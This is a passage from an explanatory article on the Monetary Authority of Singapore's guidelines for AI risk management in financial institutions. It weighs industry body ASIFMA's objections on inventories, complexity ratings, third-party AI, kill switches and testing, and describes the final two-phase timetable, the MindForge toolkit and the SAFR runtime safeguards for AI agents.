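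The infrastructure would have to be adequate for the AI in use, including its resilience and security. ASIFMA's response shows that paragraph 5.3 even covered types of processor. The bank would need capacity for surges in demand as well as ordinary days. If its payment app fails and thousands of customers turn to the chatbot at once, the chatbot must be able to handle the load, or the bank must have enough staff to answer them.

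## What did the industry object to, and what did MAS decide?

Respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach that scales with risk, according to the MAS statement that Tan quotes. ASIFMA, a trade body with about 150 member firms, also backed the approach but asked MAS, over eleven pages, to change or clarify the text.

ASIFMA's members include banks, asset managers, law firms and providers of market infrastructure. They would bear much of the cost of complying, so ASIFMA's response is good evidence of what large firms found difficult, but not of what customers wanted. The response discloses some divisions among members. For example, "most members" objected to using complexity in risk ratings, and members disagreed about whether MAS should publish guidance or a template for the AI inventory.

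Early news reports of the Final Guidelines concentrate on third-party AI, the timetable and AI agents, so the outcome is clearest on those three.

### The committee and the inventory

ASIFMA's members "firmly" opposed having to set up a dedicated committee for AI. They argued that most firms already have a risk or cybersecurity committee that brings several departments together, or a senior risk officer who could take responsibility for AI. They also wanted to rely on global or regional committees, and to let the responsible officer work outside Singapore.

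MAS had some reason to want a separate body, since an existing committee may consider only its own specialty or leave little time for AI. But a firm can fix both problems by changing the committee's membership and giving it a clear mandate, so ASIFMA's objection is strong where a suitable committee exists. The request about the officer is weaker, since someone who covers a dozen countries may know little about the Singapore business.

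ASIFMA argued that recording every AI use in full in the inventory would be an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting new tools. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and minimal details for the rest, similar to the registers that MAS already requires for outsourcing and technology risk.

A firm can't know which AI uses are low-risk until it has found and rated them all, so it needs an entry for each. But each entry doesn't need all ten attributes in the draft. For the invented bank's research summariser, four would probably be enough: its purpose, its owner, its rating and the model it runs on.

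ASIFMA also asked which uses of AI count as Singaporean. For example, an analyst in Singapore might serve Indonesian clients with a model that colleagues run from London. MAS could have based its answer on the location of the analyst, the clients or the model.

### Is complexity a good guide to risk?

Most of ASIFMA's members did not want complexity to be a main dimension of risk ratings. They said a simple model may be high-risk if it materially affects clients, while a complex internal tool may be low-risk.

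The invented bank's loan model and research summariser illustrate this contrast. When the bank added up points for all three dimensions, the loan model only tied with the chatbot. If the bank left out complexity, the summariser would score two, the chatbot four and the loan model six, which is a more sensible order.

However, the contrast shows only that complexity is a bad substitute for impact and reliance, and MAS had proposed to use all three. A fairer test would compare two tools that differ only in complexity. Suppose two banks each use a model to decide most loan applications, one a scorecard with eight inputs and the other a neural network with thousands. If the scorecard starts rejecting every self-employed applicant, an analyst can probably find the faulty input in an afternoon. If the neural network does the same, finding the cause may take weeks, so the error may last longer.

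ASIFMA's fallback position is more persuasive. It would accept complexity and novelty as secondary factors that adjust a rating that is based on impact and reliance. The invented bank's preferred rule is similar, since it starts from impact.

ASIFMA also has a good point about agents. If every agent counts as complex, complexity can't distinguish an agent that books meeting rooms from one that trades shares. ASIFMA also claims that regulators around the world are putting less weight on complexity, but this is harder to assess because ASIFMA names none of them.

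### AI that suppliers use

According to ASIFMA, most firms wanted the third-party rules to cover only AI that they procure themselves, not AI that a supplier uses while delivering some other service. Most suppliers will soon use AI somewhere, and a bank can hardly validate a model that it did not choose or configure and that runs entirely on the supplier's systems.

ASIFMA proposed instead that a firm's duties depend on how much control and visibility it has. Providers would remain accountable for the parts they control, and could support this with attestations and certifications. ASIFMA also wanted to narrow the rules on notice of new AI features, for instance by applying them only to general-purpose model providers that contract directly with the firm.

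The distinction between buying AI and buying a service that uses it would seem rather arbitrary to a customer. Suppose a bank hires a call centre whose staff read out answers drafted by AI. If the AI is wrong, the bank's customers get wrong answers even though the bank never bought the AI. But if the bank's caterer plans menus with AI, MAS has little reason to care. The importance of the service matters more here than who bought the AI. ASIFMA itself points to a suitable test in MAS's outsourcing guidelines, which focuses on the potential impact of a failure and would cover the call centre but not the caterer.

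According to CNA, MAS's Final Guidelines keep institutions accountable for AI used in delivered services, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. This seems wider than ASIFMA's proposal to limit the rules to procured AI, since it covers the call centre's drafting tool, which a third party operates. But being accountable for a system does not necessarily mean applying every control to it. The bank might check a sample of the call centre's answers each week without examining the model.

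### Replication, kill switches and testing

The draft envisaged replicating an AI system's results. ASIFMA called this unrealistic even for traditional machine learning, and harder still for models that keep updating after launch. It suggested that MAS focus on whether a firm's processes and methods are auditable.

ASIFMA overstates the problem with traditional models. If a bank has kept the data, the code and the random starting values, it can usually retrain a traditional credit model and get nearly the same results. The objection is stronger for a model that updates itself every day, because the version that refused an applicant in March no longer exists in June unless the bank saved a copy. Auditing the bank's methods would not explain that refusal, so the bank would still need a record of it.

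ASIFMA also warned that kill switches may not be feasible for some system designs. If a bank turns off a fraud detector that screens every card payment, for example, it must either block all payments or let them all through unchecked. Milder measures, such as disabling one function, avoid that choice but leave a faulty system partly running.

In its comments on testing, ASIFMA proposed letting firms deploy AI before they finish evaluating it, provided they have piloted it on a small scale. This would do little harm with a tool that summarises research, but ASIFMA did not clearly limit the proposal to low-risk tools. If a bank piloted a loan model on 300 applicants, a minority that made up 2% of applicants would be represented by only about six people, far too few to reveal unfair treatment.

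Another objection was that the draft mentioned AI agents but still relied on the assumptions of traditional machine learning. ASIFMA wanted MAS to describe outcomes in general terms, arguing that detailed rules would soon be outdated. But it asked for more guidance on systems in which several agents work together, including how risks grow along a chain of agents.

For example, one agent might misread an applicant's monthly income of $5,800 as $8,500. A second agent correctly calculates that someone with that income can afford the loan, and a third approves it under the bank's rules. Only the first agent made a mistake, so separate tests of the other two would find nothing wrong.

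One document can hardly be both as general and as detailed as ASIFMA wanted, but MAS could keep the Guidelines general and put the details in separate, voluntary publications. It published two of these with the industry in 2026.

### The Final Guidelines and their timetable

The Final Guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations. Institutions should:

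- strengthen oversight of AI risks, with clear accountabilities;
- identify, assess and manage those risks across the AI life cycle;
- manage the risks of third-party AI;
- apply the Guidelines in proportion to risk.

Tan adds that oversight by the board and senior management includes setting a clear risk appetite, frameworks, policies and procedures. The list of key expectations differs from the draft's four areas. Third-party AI and proportionality are now separate expectations. Capability and capacity are not listed, but Digital Policy Alert shows that the Final Guidelines still cover capability.

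ASIFMA had complained that the draft dwelt on AI's risks and barely mentioned its benefits, which might make firms think that MAS disapproved of AI. In its October statement, MAS noted that regulators and international bodies want firms to benefit from AI as well as manage its risks.

MAS had proposed a single transition period of 12 months. ASIFMA did not object, provided that MAS supplied checklists, toolkits and templates in the meantime. In the same answer, though, it asked MAS to consider a longer or phased timetable, and named the inventory, life cycle controls and third-party governance as areas that might need more time. MAS settled on two phases:

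| Area | Sections in the draft | Sections in the final text | Time proposed | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight; risk management systems | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 12 months | 7 October 2027 |
| Life cycle controls; capability | 4 and 5 | 5 and 6 | 12 months | 7 October 2028 |

Institutions therefore have 24 months for the second group, twice as long as MAS had proposed. The draft treated the inventory as part of the risk management systems, so if MAS left it there, institutions still have only 12 months to complete it. The draft put third-party AI under life cycle controls, so its detailed controls would fall in the second phase. The timetable partly matches ASIFMA's request, but ASIFMA's response may not have caused the change.

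Section numbers in the Final Guidelines are one higher than in the consultation draft. For example, the text that ASIFMA discusses as paragraph 4.11, on third-party AI, is probably in Section 5 of the Final Guidelines.

A bank that had rated its loan model high-risk but did nothing about it during the year between the two deadlines, which ends in October 2028, would probably struggle to explain the delay to its supervisor.

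### The MindForge toolkit

Some of the practical help that ASIFMA wanted came before the Final Guidelines. On 20 March 2026, seven weeks after comments closed, MAS released an AI risk management toolkit from the second phase of Project MindForge. Rajah & Tann note that MAS was still reviewing feedback on its draft at that point.

Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore's MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit* reports that MAS developed the toolkit with 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and other companies. Its main document, the *AI Risk Management Operationalisation Handbook*, gives practical guidance on traditional AI, generative AI and agents. The handbook's four parts mirror the draft guidelines: scope and oversight, risk management, the AI life cycle, and "enablers" such as skills and infrastructure.

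In a supplement's case studies, financial institutions describe how they manage AI, what they found difficult and what they learned. A firm that has never built an AI inventory can see how another built one. But the institutions were describing their own work, and those that join such a project are probably better prepared than most.

The toolkit only partly meets ASIFMA's condition. ASIFMA had asked for self-assessment checklists, and for simpler templates to help small firms with inventories, risk ratings and controls. A small payments firm may struggle to apply methods that large banks developed for themselves. The industry also wrote the handbook to fit the draft guidelines, so readers have to check it against the final version.

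The next phase of this work will build on BuildFin.ai, an MAS initiative that brings together technology providers, research institutes and others, according to Mondo Visione. In July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore set up a taskforce on cyber and technology risks from the most advanced AI models, Tan reports.

### Safeguards for AI agents

MAS published a separate framework for AI agents on 3 July 2026, together with leading financial institutions and financial technology companies. It is called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). "Runtime" means while the software is operating. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework covers agents that act by themselves, for instance by making payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit, rather than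 those that only make recommendations.

Baker McKenzie (2026) describes three elements: what an agent has authority to do, how the institution assesses each action before the agent takes it, and what records the institution keeps in case something goes wrong.

Suppose a wealth manager lets an AI agent buy listed shares for clients, but requires a person to approve any purchase above $20,000. The agent proposes a $15,000 purchase, which the software checks against the rules and allows. When the agent proposes a $50,000 purchase, the software holds the order until an employee approves it. The firm records both proposals, the checks and the decisions so that it can later find out what happened and compensate a client if necessary.

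This approach deals with part of ASIFMA's complaint about traditional machine learning. A firm cannot test in advance every action an agent might choose, but it can check each action as it comes up. Checking actions individually can still miss harm that results from several acceptable actions together. The agent in the example could buy $15,000 of the same company's shares ten times, so the firm would also need a limit on the total.

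SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future rules. Before MAS issued the Final Guidelines, its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, answered a question about whether SAFR could become mandatory. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS made no commitment and said it would keep developing good practices with the industry while reviewing its supervisory expectations.

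The Final Guidelines already cover agents, and in the consultation planned for 2027 MAS will ask what further guidance on them would be useful.

Agents remained a prominent topic after October. On 18 November, Gan (2026), in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, announced three national AI missions for financial services, including one on safe transactions by agents. A day earlier, Tan Nai Lun (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, reported the former MAS head's warning that banks and wealth managers must limit agents' autonomy over clients' money. In the same report, Minister of State Alvin Tan said Singapore wanted guardrails in finance but that they must be proportionate to risk.

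Menon asked why anyone would give an agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager". Portfolio managers work within limits on what they may buy and how much, and a firm could write similar limits into an agent's software. But those limits may be too loose for an agent, because it could repeat one bad trade in thousands of accounts before anyone noticed.
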